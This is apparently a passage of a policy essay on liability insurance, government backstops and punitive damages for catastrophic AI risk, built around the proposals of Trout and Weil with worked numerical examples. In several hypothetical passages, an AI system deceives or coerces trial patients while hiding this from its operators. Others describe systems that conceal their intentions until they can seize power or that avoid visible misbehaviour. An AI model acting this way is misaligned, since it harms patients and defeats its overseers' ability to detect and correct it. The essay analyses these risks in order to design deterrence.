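The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is above 0.1% will usually expect more people to share that view than someone who disagrees would. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the average prediction, so her best way to earn a high score is to say what she thinks. The same holds for an expert who believes the risk is lower. But this is true only if the expert expects most of the others to be honest too.

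Developers have a reason to lie, since a lower estimate means a lower fee. Trout proposes paying much more for high scores, or ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Most of the experts would have no stake in the result, and the government would fine anyone who colluded. But if a developer's answers didn't affect its own fee, it could exaggerate the risk to raise its rivals' fees. Trout sees this as useful because it would make collusion harder, but the exaggerated estimates would still be inaccurate.

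The method also cannot ensure that honest experts are right. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median expert put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5%, and one in ten put it at 25% or more. Because experts disagree this much, the fee would depend heavily on whom the agency asked and how it combined their answers. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

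Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for how efficiently the developer's algorithms use it. Such a fee could fail to reward safety, the same flaw he found in the old federal fees for nuclear power. To reward a careful developer, the survey would have to cover that developer's own models and safeguards.

He would spend the fees on safety research, and would add more public money to projects that several developers supported. Under the formula he adopts, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. If four developers gave $1 million each, the total would be $16 million, of which the government would pay $12 million. Developers would thus have a reason to support research that helped all of them. But money spent on research would not be available to victims,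 who would depend on taxpayers to fund the government's promise.

### A layered backstop

Trout and colleagues suggest combining these sources of money, with private cover paying first and the government last. They give no amounts, so the figures in this example are invented.

| Source of money | Pays for losses between | Who provides it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary insurance | $0 and $1 billion | Insurers and reinsurers | Before the accident |
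| Mutual | $1 billion and $5 billion | All member developers | Mostly before |
| Catastrophe bonds | $5 billion and $10 billion | Investors | Before |
| The developer's own assets | $10 billion and $50 billion | The developer responsible | After |
| Shared residual liability | $50 billion and $100 billion | The other developers | After |
| Government backstop | Above $100 billion | Taxpayers, less any fees | After |

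If a developer owed $150 billion, the government would pay $50 billion. Insurance, the mutual and the bonds would together pay only $10 billion, and developers would pay the other $90 billion.

A government that promised this cover in advance could ask in return for better security, more openness about risks, and payments into programmes that deal with the disruption AI causes, as Trout and colleagues suggest. The government could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of whether a model helps people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. No private company could produce these scores, so public cover could in this way improve the pricing of private cover.

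### Calls for a federal backstop in 2026

CSIS urged Congress in 2026 to prepare a layered backstop, modelled on Price-Anderson, for correlated AI losses too large for private insurers, and to introduce it in stages. It also wanted the government to build a database of AI incidents, because without one nobody would have the data to price the cover. The law review article *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also takes Price-Anderson as its model. Some industry officials have called for a federal backstop too, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

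The government could start by finding out how large the losses from AI might be. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that destroys data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes doing the same for AI. The terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run, and more than 90% of the relevant insurers respond.

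This would complement Trout's survey, because insurers would estimate the cost of a disaster and experts would estimate its probability. But insurers would report what they expected to pay, which may be far less than the harm. An insurer that excluded AI from all its policies could truthfully report that an AI disaster would cost it nothing.

Congress seems unlikely to create a backstop soon. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that competing AI proposals were unlikely to advance in the near term, leaving developers' liability unresolved. The history of cyber insurance is also discouraging. Lawfare's *A Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Premature* notes that policymakers had already discussed a cyber backstop for at least a decade. The Lloyd's insurance market wanted a narrow one, perhaps because a broad one might displace Lloyd's own emergency fund, while an association of corporate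 risk managers, whose members buy insurance, wanted it to cover every part of the economy.

The Trump administration has said more about who should be liable than about who should pay when a developer cannot. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that Congress should not exempt AI developers from liability, because liability was the best way to make them build safe systems (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). In October, Eastland (2026) expected this approach to lead to disputes over who would pay (*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). By November, officials on the president's AI task force wanted agencies to ease liability to encourage disclosure (Eastland 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*).

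A backstop passes the cost of an accident to taxpayers instead of leaving it with victims, as an exemption does. But Bessent's argument against an exemption also applies to a free backstop, because both would leave developers with less to lose.

### Whether public cover makes developers careless

Trout replies that governments already bear this risk. After a major disaster, a government could not credibly refuse to help the victims or to rescue an industry the economy depended on. Developers know this and pay nothing for the protection. An explicit programme would at least let the government charge for it.

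The reply is right about the government's position but does not show that a backstop would leave developers as careful as they are now. Emergency aid to victims does not cancel what the developer owes, so the developer can still lose all its assets, whereas a backstop that paid the developer's debts would protect it from that loss.

In the earlier example, a developer with $100 billion to lose has a 1% chance each year of causing $300 billion of damage. A safeguard that halves this risk reduces the expected harm by $1.5 billion a year. The safeguard's value to the developer depends on how the government designs the backstop.

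| Arrangement | What the safeguard saves the developer per year |
|---|---|
| No backstop | $500 million |
| Free backstop above $10 billion | $50 million |
| The same backstop, with a fixed fee | $50 million |
| The same backstop, with a fee equal to the expected payout | $1.5 billion |

With a free backstop, the developer has only a tenth as much reason to adopt the safeguard as it would without one. A fixed fee raises money but does not change this, because the developer pays the same fee with or without the safeguard. Trout makes a similar criticism of the American fund for oil spills, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel. A fee that tracks the risk gives the developer the right incentive, but only if the agency can see the safeguard and judge how much it reduces the risk.

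If the government cannot measure the risk well enough to set such a fee, it can start the backstop at a higher loss. A backstop that began at $100 billion would leave the developer in the example with as much to lose as before and would still pay victims the other $200 billion.

### Disasters that leave nobody to pay

All these arrangements could compensate victims of a disaster that people and institutions survived, but none could compensate anyone for human extinction. Trout points out that this limit applies to governments too.

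Pools, catastrophe bonds and government cover could not compensate anyone after human extinction. They could still make developers more careful beforehand, but privately sold cover would do so only indirectly. An investor has no reason to demand a higher coupon for the risk of extinction, because he would die whether or not he held the bond. A mutual would never have to pay a claim for extinction, so a developer's rivals would never have to contribute to one. Trout and colleagues hope that cover for smaller disasters will help, since some of the failures that might cause them could also lead to extinction. That seems plausible for a system that escapes its developer's control, but an insurer would still charge only for the part of the risk that could cost it money.

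Trout's government fee is the only one of these proposals that could charge for extinction directly, because the government would base it on the harm rather than on its own expected payouts. But at $10 million per death, the loss of eight billion lives comes to $80 quadrillion, so a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction would carry a fee of $80 billion. That is nearly all the cash OpenAI was likely to have at the end of 2026. If experts put the risk at even one in 100,000, the fee would be $800 billion, which would amount to a ban. A government that wanted developers to keep training such models would have to value extinction at far less than $80 quadrillion, and it could not work out how much less from a survey about probabilities.

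## How the threshold enters a damages award

Weil would have courts make AI developers pay for the risk of uninsurable disasters by awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents. The size of the award would depend on the expected harm above the insurability threshold.

His usual example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system struggles to recruit patients honestly, and instead of telling the people in charge, it deceives or coerces patients into taking part. Some of them suffer serious side effects and sue. The company presumably thought the system was safe, or it would not have used it. A system with more ambitious goals might have hidden its dishonesty until it could do much more harm.

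Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives figures for the example. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages.

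### The formula

A real system might hurt people in several ways, and only some of those accidents would have much to do with the larger risk. Weil's forum post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages, S, that one plaintiff should receive:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Total expected harm from the defendant's conduct that would be practically non-compensable |
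| CP | The plaintiff's own compensatory damages |
| CT | Total expected harm from the defendant's conduct that ordinary damages could compensate |
| EP | Elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury |
| EA | Average elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to all the compensable harms |

The fraction CP/CT divides N among plaintiffs according to how much harm each suffered. Plaintiffs whose injuries are more closely related to the uninsurable risk have higher elasticities and so receive more. The elasticity is 1 if the precautions that would halve a plaintiff's expected harm would also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they would reduce that risk by only 10%.

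Suppose the clinical-trial system could hurt patients either by deceiving them or by miscalculating a dose, and each kind of accident accounts for half of the expected compensation. Making the system honest would also make a catastrophe less likely, so deception has an elasticity of 1. Better arithmetic would do little to prevent a catastrophe, so dosing errors have an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6. For each dollar of compensation, a deceived patient would receive five times as much in punitive damages as a patient who got the wrong dose.

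The elasticities affect how plaintiffs share N but not its size. If every accident the system could cause had an elasticity of 0.2, each plaintiff's elasticity would equal the average and the developer would still owe all of N, even though every accident was only weakly related to the catastrophe. The awards add up to N, on average, only if EA is weighted toward the accidents that account for more of the expected compensation.

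A developer that makes small accidents rarer without reducing N pays less compensation but the same expected punitive damages, because a smaller CT makes each punitive award larger. If it reduces N, it pays less even if small accidents remain just as common. Weil designed the formula to have this effect, but he notes that a developer that eliminates the small accidents altogether pays no punitive damages.

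### Four possible outcomes

In an illustration with invented figures, a developer releases a system that could cause any of four accidents.

| Harm | Probability | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 1 in 100 | $20 million |
| $50 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $50 million |
| $500 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $50 million |
| $100 trillion | 1 in a million | $100 million |

The total expected harm is $220 million. Nearly half of it comes from the least likely accident, which would cause harm equivalent to ten million deaths valued at $10 million each.

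The threshold determines which accidents belong in N and which in CT. If it is $10 billion, only the $2 billion accident is below it, so CT is $20 million and N is $200 million. If it is $100 billion, the $50 billion accident moves from N to CT. The last column of the next table shows N divided by CT, the punitive damages each plaintiff would receive per dollar of compensation if all the elasticities were equal.

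| Threshold | N, counting harms in full | N, counting only the excess | CT | Punitive damages per dollar of compensation (full counting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $200 million | $189 million | $20 million | $10.00 |
| $100 billion | $150 million | $140 million | $70 million | $2.14 |
| $1 trillion | $100 million | $99 million | $120 million | $0.83 |

A court could calculate N by counting either the whole of a harm that exceeds the threshold or only the part above it. Weil's comments to AXRP suggest counting the whole, since he said that risks of harms above the threshold would go into the punitive calculation. But if the $50 billion accident happened, a developer with $10 billion of cover would still pay the victims $10 billion, so counting the whole harm would charge the developer twice for the first $10 billion. Counting only the excess avoids this, but it would undercharge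 for the risk of human extinction or the collapse of the courts, after which the developer would pay nothing.

Full counting and excess counting differ by the threshold multiplied by the probability of exceeding it, which is about $11 million when the threshold is $10 billion. The choice matters most for harms just above the threshold. A 1-in-1,000 chance of $9.9 billion of harm adds nothing to N under either method, while the same chance of $10.1 billion adds $10.1 million under full counting but only $100,000 under excess counting. A legislature that wants to avoid lawsuits over which side of the threshold a risk falls on has a good reason to count only the excess.

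### An award larger than the threshold

Suppose the threshold is $10 billion, the elasticities are equal, and the $2 billion accident happens. With full counting, the victims together receive $200 million × ($2 billion / $20 million) = $20 billion in punitive damages. Counting only the excess would lower this to $18.9 billion.

Because the accident had only a 1% chance of happening, the developer must face a bill of $20 billion for its expected payment to be $200 million. Compensation brings the total to $22 billion, more than twice the threshold at which the law stopped relying on ordinary damages because nobody could be expected to pay them. A developer with only $10 billion would lose an average of $100 million to this accident instead of $220 million, so the award meant to solve the judgment-proof problem is still limited by what the developer can pay.

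A court could cap the developer's total bill at the threshold, which would leave $8 billion for punitive damages. The developer would then expect to pay $80 million for a risk of $200 million. A $10 billion threshold would also understate what a rich developer could pay. Anthropic's $237 billion, for example, would cover the full $22 billion ten times over. A higher threshold would not remove the problem. At a threshold of $100 billion, punitive damages for the $50 billion accident would be about $107 billion. At $1 trillion, punitive damages for the $500 billion accident would be about $417 billion. Adding compensation would bring the total to $917 billion, which is below the threshold but nearly four times what Anthropic had.

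Frequent small accidents would reduce the award. Suppose the developer also expects its system to cause 18 accidents of $10 million each. These add $180 million to CT, making it equal to N, so every plaintiff receives one dollar in punitive damages per dollar of compensation. The punitive award for the $2 billion accident is then $2 billion. This reduction requires the small accidents to be as closely related to the larger risk as the $2 billion accident is. If they are unrelated to that risk, the elasticities assign all of N to the $2 billion accident, and the award returns to $20 billion.

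Weil recognises a limit of this kind. He writes that if there are 1,000 warning cases for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the most that anyone can insure. If there are only ten, punitive damages are unlikely to make developers guard against the most extreme risks. If the most anyone could insure were $10 billion, the limit would be $10 trillion with 1,000 warning cases and $100 billion with ten.

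This rule applies to one catastrophe at a time, but a single system may be capable of causing several. The $20 billion award in the illustration consists of $5 billion for the $50 billion accident, $5 billion for the $500 billion one and $10 billion for the $100 trillion one. A developer with $10 billion could pay any one of these amounts but not all three.

### Expected harm or actual harm

These calculations treat CT as the harm that the developer could have expected when it released the system. Weil's post defines it that way, but later describes estimating CT by working out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. The two amounts can differ greatly. If the $2 billion accident is the only one that happens, the actual harm is $2 billion, the victims' share of it is 100%, and the punitive award falls from $20 billion to N, which is $200 million.

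A $200 million award is much easier to pay, and it deters far less. The accident has a 1% chance of happening, so the developer expects to pay only $2 million in punitive damages for a risk of $200 million. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would halve the probability of all four accidents. If CT means expected harm, the safeguard saves the developer $110 million on average and is well worth buying. If CT means actual harm, it saves only about $11.5 million, nearly all of it in ordinary compensation, and the developer would refuse it. (Both figures leave out what the developer would lose in one of the larger disasters.)

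Weil has used both versions. In the clinical trial, he divides the whole $2 billion among the patients who were hurt, without asking how likely the system was to hurt anyone. If that chance was one in ten, the developer expected to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. But his rule about 1,000 warning cases works only if CT means expected harm, because otherwise the award would not fall as warning cases become more common. Expected harm also fits his stated aim, that developers should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. The abstract of the full paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes the same aim as pulling expected liability forward into cases that courts can compensate.

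Confusing actual harm with expected harm would matter little if accidents were frequent, because a system that causes many small accidents will usually do about as much harm as its developer expected. Weil's reason for using actual harm is that a company will withdraw a system once it proves dangerous, so a court can add up the damage. But this counts only the systems that cause accidents. For every developer whose system caused the $2 billion accident, 99 others took the same risk and paid nothing. A statute would therefore have to explicitly define CT as expected harm and deal with the very large awards that result.

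### Estimating the risk in court

Juries already estimate compensatory damages, but they have no experience estimating N. Weil suggests that juries rely on tests by organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which examine AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. For each way in which a system might cause a catastrophe, the testers would estimate the chance that it is capable of doing so and the chance that it would if it were capable. If each chance is 1%, the probability of the catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, so a catastrophe costing $500 billion would add $50 million to N. The total would be a lower bound, because testers will miss some possibilities.

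The estimate has to describe the risk as it looked when the developer decided to train or release the system. After the accident, the jury knows that the system was dangerous, but also that the developer will probably withdraw it before it does anything worse. Weil would set both facts aside and ask what a reasonable person would have thought beforehand, given what the developer knew or should have known. Elsewhere he counts it as an advantage of lawsuits that the jury can learn from how the system failed. The two positions are compatible if the jury uses the accident only as evidence of what the developer should have discovered, but few jurors would find it easy to limit themselves to that use.

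In almost every American state, Weil told AXRP, nobody can sue for what the dead person lost by dying. Relatives can claim for the money and care they have lost, and the estate can claim for medical bills, lost wages and pain before death. If courts applied these rules literally, a quick and painless human extinction would add nothing to N, because it would leave no relatives to lose anything. Weil doubts that a court that accepted the rest of his argument would apply them so literally, but he would like legislatures to change the rules.

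Trout expects courts to improvise their estimates, which would vary widely and ignore much of the available information. Developers would get such an unreliable signal about what to fix that they might see good lawyers as a better investment than safety. He would instead collect a fee in advance.

Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of how large the risk is, and that juries need only be right on average. But being right on average is not enough when awards approach what a developer can pay. Suppose a developer has $25 billion, and the correct award is $20 billion in punitive damages plus $2 billion in compensation. If juries are equally likely to award $5 billion or $35 billion in punitive damages, they are right on average. But the developer pays $7 billion in the first case and goes bankrupt after paying $25 billion in the second, so on average it pays $16 billion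 instead of $22 billion.

A fixed formula would make awards more predictable. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed one that counts how many dangerous features on a checklist an AI system had and increases the damages steeply with each. Weil objects that the weights are arbitrary and that many of the features are matters of degree. He would accept a fixed formula if someone devised a good one, and thinks a legislature could write it into law.

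Under either approach, a developer's own safety tests would become evidence against it. Ramakrishnan's warning that liability discourages developers from investigating risks applies strongly here, because a test that revealed a large risk could add billions of dollars to an award. Weil's standard reduces the problem by also counting what the developer should have known, but a plaintiff would have to prove what a test would have found if someone had run it.

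### Malice and recklessness

American courts require at least recklessness for punitive damages. Weil compares recklessness to a very bad case of negligence, and he thinks victims of AI will often struggle to prove even ordinary negligence. Under the present rule, the patients in his clinical trial would probably receive compensation at most. Weil therefore wants to remove the recklessness requirement and combine punitive damages with strict liability, so that more victims win their cases. If only one victim in five could prove negligence, a developer would expect to pay only a fifth of N.

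Weil's argument for removing the requirement comes from the economics of deterrence. In 1998 A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which an injurer escapes paying. If a company pays for only one in four of the accidents it causes, it should pay four times the harm when a victim wins. The multiplier doesn't depend on whether the company was malicious. Weil extends the argument from victims who never sue to victims who could never collect.

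Courts have not followed Polinsky and Shavell, and Weil doubts that they will follow him. One reason he gives is that many people see punitive damages as a way for society to express disapproval, and they dislike punishing a company that took every reasonable precaution. This objection has some force against the name "punitive damages" but less against the payment. Strict liability already makes careful companies pay for the harm they do, and Weil would make them pay for the risk they create as well.

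Trout also objects that the change would affect all of tort law. Weil concedes that a court could hardly change the rule for AI alone, but he expects little effect elsewhere because federal regulation already displaces lawsuits over many other catastrophic risks. A state legislature could avoid this problem by writing a statute that covers only AI, but legislatures that reform tort law nearly always do so to limit liability. Weil hopes that a legislature considering a ban on the most powerful systems might see his proposal as the moderate option.

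He is still pursuing the proposal to award punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Harvard College (2026) advertised a February 2026 talk where he would present it again, and Ramakrishnan lists a retitled version of the full paper as forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027.

### Constitutional limits

A statute could remove the malice requirement, but not the constitutional limits that the Supreme Court has placed on punitive damages under due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court struck down a punitive award of $145 million in a case with $1 million in compensatory damages. It said that few punitive awards would be constitutional if their ratio to compensatory damages exceeded single digits, and that where compensatory damages were substantial, the limit might be as low as one to one.

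Weil's clinical trial example has a ratio of punitive to compensatory damages of 200 to 1. In the illustration, the ratio is 10 to 1 at a threshold of $10 billion and about 2 to 1 at $100 billion, and both might be too high when compensatory damages are already $2 billion. Only the $1 trillion threshold gives a ratio below one. Weil points out that some precedents allow high ratios. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), for instance, the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages against a company whose conduct had cost the plaintiff only $19,000.

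The same case bears on Trout's objection that Weil's use of punitive damages would be unprecedented. TXO had tried to cheat another company out of valuable oil and gas rights, and the leading opinion compared the award with the harm the scheme would have done if it had succeeded. So the Court has taken unrealised harm into account at least once. But TXO's scheme was deliberate, had a definite victim, and threatened harm in the millions of dollars. No court has based damages on a 1-in-a-million chance of a disaster that the defendant was trying to avoid.

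The hardest limit for Weil to satisfy concerns harm to people outside the lawsuit. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the case. Potential harm can count, but only if it is potential harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all of N is potential harm to other people. Weil's $1 trillion catastrophe is equivalent to 100,000 deaths. If the victims were a random selection of Americans, each patient's share of the expected harm would be about $6, but Weil would award each of them $20 million.

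The Court allows juries to consider harm to others when they judge how blameworthy the defendant was. This helps plaintiffs only a little, because Weil's formula uses harm to others to set the amount of the award. He argues that a statute would give developers fair notice of what they might owe, which is one of the Court's main concerns. A statute with a published formula probably would do so, but it would not change the Court's rule about harm to others.

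A legislature might instead make the developer pay the government. Weil's full paper discusses sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, which would also avoid a $20 million windfall for a patient with $100,000 of injuries. Diverting the money would not by itself escape the rule, because Oregon law already entitled the state to most of the punitive award in *Williams*. A separate civil penalty for creating the risk might escape it, since the government can act on behalf of everyone the system endangered. That penalty would have to satisfy the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

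### Whether insurance can pay punitive damages

Several states, including California and New York, do not allow insurers to pay a company's punitive damages. Their courts reason that punitive damages do not punish a wrongdoer who can pass them on to an insurer. In the illustration, a developer in such a state could insure the $2 billion of compensation but would have to pay the $20 billion of punitive damages itself. Even if the developer had proved it could insure for $10 billion, it could not use any of that cover for the punitive award.

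This would weaken another part of Weil's plan. He wants developers to carry compulsory insurance partly because some of them do not believe AI could cause a catastrophe, and a company that thinks the risk is zero will not change its behaviour to avoid a penalty for it. An insurer would be more cautious and charge for the risk whatever the developer thought. But if the policy covers only compensation for the $2 billion accident, the insurer expects to pay $20 million and has no reason to charge for the other $200 million.

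The states' reasoning applies only if the defendant did something that deserves punishment. Weil's punitive damages would apply to careful developers too, so a legislature that created them could reasonably let insurers pay them. Insurers would then have to supply $22 billion of cover for the $2 billion accident, which is more than Trout thinks any company can buy.

### Disasters without smaller warnings

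Weil's scheme also fails if a system gives no warning before it causes a catastrophe. A system that hid its intentions until it could seize power might never cause harm that led to a lawsuit. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, worried that the scheme would catch systems dangerous enough to do serious harm but not capable enough to get away with it, and would miss the most capable ones. Trout similarly doubts that courts will find many smaller harms related to the uninsurable risks.

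Weil replies that even a capable system may give early warning. It might aim only to complete its clinical trial and have no reason to avoid discovery afterwards, or it might try to gain control of computers and money and fail. Even if one system gave no warning, a similar one might, and the developer could not know in advance which kind it had built. The scheme can work without many accidents, as long as developers expect that a warning case will probably come before the catastrophe. If that expectation made them careful enough, they might never pay punitive damages.

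This seems reasonable for a system that is merely unreliable. It is less convincing for one that can recognise when it is safe to misbehave, because the abilities that would make such a system most dangerous would also help it avoid small, visible failures. If a $50 billion disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance and no smaller accident is related to it, there is no lawsuit in which a court could award damages for the risk.

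The scheme could even encourage developers to prevent the accidents that serve as warnings while leaving the danger they warn of. In the illustration, suppose the developer has $25 billion and finds a cheap way to halve the chance of the $2 billion accident without affecting the other three. The formula doubles the punitive award to $40 billion to keep expected punitive damages at $200 million. But the developer cannot pay more than $25 billion in total, so its expected bill for the accident falls from $220 million to $125 million, although the expected harm falls by only $10 million. If it prevents the accident completely, the bill falls to zero and the other $200 million of expected harm remains.

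Weil acknowledges both problems but sees no strong reason to think either is likely. He says that if warning cases turn out to be rare, governments might have to require approval before a developer releases a system, much as drug regulators do for medicines.

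## Where to set the threshold

A legislature that adopted Weil's scheme would have to choose the amount of harm at which punitive damages replace ordinary ones. Weil and Trout have mentioned four possible figures, the highest 100 times the lowest. None comes from a study of what AI developers can pay.

### Four candidate figures

The lowest figure, $10 billion, is the most that Weil understands insurance policies to cover. Even that is high for AI, since OpenAI's reported AI cover is at most $300 million. A $10 billion threshold therefore suits only a developer that could add several billion dollars of its own money to its insurance.

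Trout thinks any one company's policies could pay at most $20 billion in total, but he did not propose that figure as a legal threshold. He says he used the limit of commercial insurance to avoid guessing how much harm AI might do.

On the AXRP podcast, Weil used a hypothetical $100 billion policy to show how a developer might raise its threshold. He did not claim that anyone could buy such a policy. A developer as rich as Anthropic might be able to pay that much without insurance.

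Weil's full paper assumed an insurability threshold of $1 trillion. He told AXRP that he would like to test the limits of what is insurable, and that this needs more work before his scheme is fully ready. A trillion dollars is nearly the whole surplus of American property and casualty insurers, so no developer could buy that much cover. The figure also fits badly with Weil's clinical trial example, in which the possible catastrophe does $1 trillion of harm on average. If it always did exactly that much, and the court counted only harm above $1 trillion, the patients would receive no punitive damages. With a $10 billion threshold, they would share $1.98 billion.

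*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) gives no figure for the maximum size of an insurable risk, but expects this to become a central question for insurers and policymakers. It says damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, for example after the failure of an AI system that controlled critical infrastructure, might push the limits of insurability. Three of the seven authors worked for a Japanese insurer or its research company.

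### What a wrong figure costs

The earlier example of a system with four possible accidents helps compare the candidate thresholds. The accidents would cost $2 billion, $50 billion, $500 billion and $100 trillion, and the expected harm is $220 million. If the court counts only the part of each harm above the threshold, and the developer pays any punitive damages it owes, the right threshold is the most the developer could pay in compensation.

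If the developer can pay $10 billion and the threshold is $1 trillion, the developer pays nothing for harm between those two amounts. The $50 billion accident has a 1-in-1,000 chance and would leave $40 billion unpaid, which is $40 million in expected harm. The $500 billion accident adds $49 million and the $100 trillion one adds about $1 million. In total, about $90 million of expected harm goes uncompensated, and the developer pays no punitive damages for it either.

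Suppose the developer can pay $100 billion but the threshold is only $10 billion. The developer pays for about $49 million of expected harm twice, once through punitive damages after a smaller accident and again through compensation if a larger one happens. Of this, $40 million comes from the $50 billion accident and $9 million from the $500 billion one.

The table gives the error for each candidate. "Unpaid" means that the developer pays for that part of the expected harm in neither way.

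| Threshold | Developer can pay $1 billion | Developer can pay $10 billion | Developer can pay $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $20 million unpaid | No error | $49 million paid twice |
| $20 billion | $31 million unpaid | $11 million unpaid | $38 million paid twice |
| $100 billion | $69 million unpaid | $49 million unpaid | No error |
| $1 trillion | $110 million unpaid | $90 million unpaid | $41 million unpaid |

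These errors change which precautions a developer takes. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chances of the $50 billion and $500 billion accidents, reducing expected harm by $50 million. With the right threshold, the safeguard would save the developer the same $50 million. A developer that can pay $10 billion but has a $1 trillion threshold would save only $5.5 million, so it would refuse the safeguard even at $10 million, leaving society $40 million worse off. A developer that can pay $100 billion but has a $10 billion threshold would save $74.5 million, so it would buy the safeguard even at $70 million, which is $20 million more than the safeguard is worth.

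### Why Weil would start low

Weil would start with a low threshold and let developers prove that they can cover more. The best argument for this order is that a developer knows its own finances and insurance much better than a court does. A developer whose threshold is too low loses money, so it has a reason to produce the evidence. If the threshold is too high, the developer has every reason to keep quiet, and future victims can't challenge it because they don't yet know who they are. Lawyers call a rule that deliberately favours the less informed side a penalty default.

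A threshold that is too high could therefore last until a disaster exposed it. Weil rejects the Price-Anderson Act, the nuclear liability law, as a model for AI because it leaves society to bear the harm above the operators' limit, and he wants AI developers to bear that risk themselves. A threshold that is too high would also leave society with that risk. If a developer could pay only $10 billion, Weil's own $1 trillion figure would leave society to bear the harm between those two amounts.

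A low threshold adds no cost for the developers of most systems. If a customer-service chatbot's worst possible accident would cost $2 billion, its developer owes the same under all four candidate thresholds. A developer pays twice only if its system could do more than $10 billion of harm and the developer could in fact have compensated the victims.

But the developer will correct a low threshold only if the proof costs less than the overcharge. At 6% of the limit, the lowest price that insurers mentioned to Trout, another $90 billion of cover would cost $5.4 billion a year, if anyone sold it. No developer would spend that to avoid paying $49 million twice. A developer that already had $100 billion in the bank could prove it for much less, so starting low works well only if the law lets developers count their own money as well as insurance.

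### When overcharging would be the worse mistake

Liability that exceeds the harm can stop useful systems from reaching the public. Suppose the system in the illustration would earn its developer $250 million before any damages. Its expected harm is $220 million, so society gains $30 million if the developer releases it. If the developer has to pay for $49 million of that harm twice, it expects to pay $269 million in damages and does not release the system.

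If the threshold is too high, a developer may release a system it should have kept back. The developer that can pay $10 billion and has a $1 trillion threshold expects to pay only $130 million. It would release the system even if it earned only $140 million from it, and society would lose $80 million. On these figures, undercharging is worse than overcharging.

The balance changes if most of the benefit goes to people who do not pay the developer. Suppose the first system would also speed up medical research worth $500 million to patients. Withholding it would then cost society $530 million. Overcharging is therefore the worse mistake when a system brings large benefits to outsiders and the extra charge stops its release.

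Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have raised a similar worry about strict liability in general. Weil replies that strict liability, properly applied, discourages innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. He would have the government use grants, tax credits or prizes to reward activities that help outsiders. The first part of his reply does not help here, because strict liability, properly applied, would not make developers pay for the same harm twice. The subsidies would help if the government actually paid for the research. If a legislature set a low threshold and never funded the subsidies, society could still lose the medical benefits.

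LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's plans for governing AI, is more optimistic. It argues that liability can reduce risk at low cost without discouraging innovation, especially under uncertainty. That is plausible when the developer pays for the harm once. But uncertainty makes the threshold harder to get right, and a developer that cannot predict where a court will set it may hold back a system worth releasing.

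Self-driving cars show how much harm delay can do. Weil and colleagues would consider easing liability for technologies that are demonstrably safer than what they replace, and they report that vehicle collisions kill about 40,000 Americans a year. If a driving system could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a month would lead to more than 300 deaths. A $10 billion threshold would rarely delay these cars, because crashes usually happen one at a time, but it could do so if one software update might disable brakes across a whole fleet.

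Customers would bear part of any overcharge because, as Geistfeld points out, they ultimately pay for companies' liabilities through higher prices. Anat Lior, a legal scholar cited by Weil and colleagues, predicts that strict liability would drive companies with few resources out of the market for fear of bankruptcy. A low threshold would add little to that fear, since compensation for a $2 billion accident would bankrupt a developer with $1 billion at any threshold.

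A starting threshold of $10 billion seems right for most developers, because few could pay anything close to $100 billion. It would be too low for the richest developers from the start, so a legislature that chose it would need to make sure it could be raised quickly.

### Whose money counts

A developer's capacity to pay can be measured in several ways. Suppose a developer holds $10 billion of cover, could buy $20 billion, and has $90 billion of its own that it could pay to victims. Its threshold is $10 billion if the law counts only the cover it holds, $20 billion if the law counts the cover the market would sell it, and $100 billion if the law adds its own funds to the cover it holds. The developer can pay $100 billion, so the first two measures understate its capacity, and the last column of the table shows the consequences of choosing the wrong measure.

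Basing the threshold on the largest policy in the market works worst when the developer is small. A company with no insurance and $1 billion of its own would have a $20 billion threshold because insurers were willing to sell that much coverage to someone else. In the illustration, $31 million of expected harm would then go unpaid.

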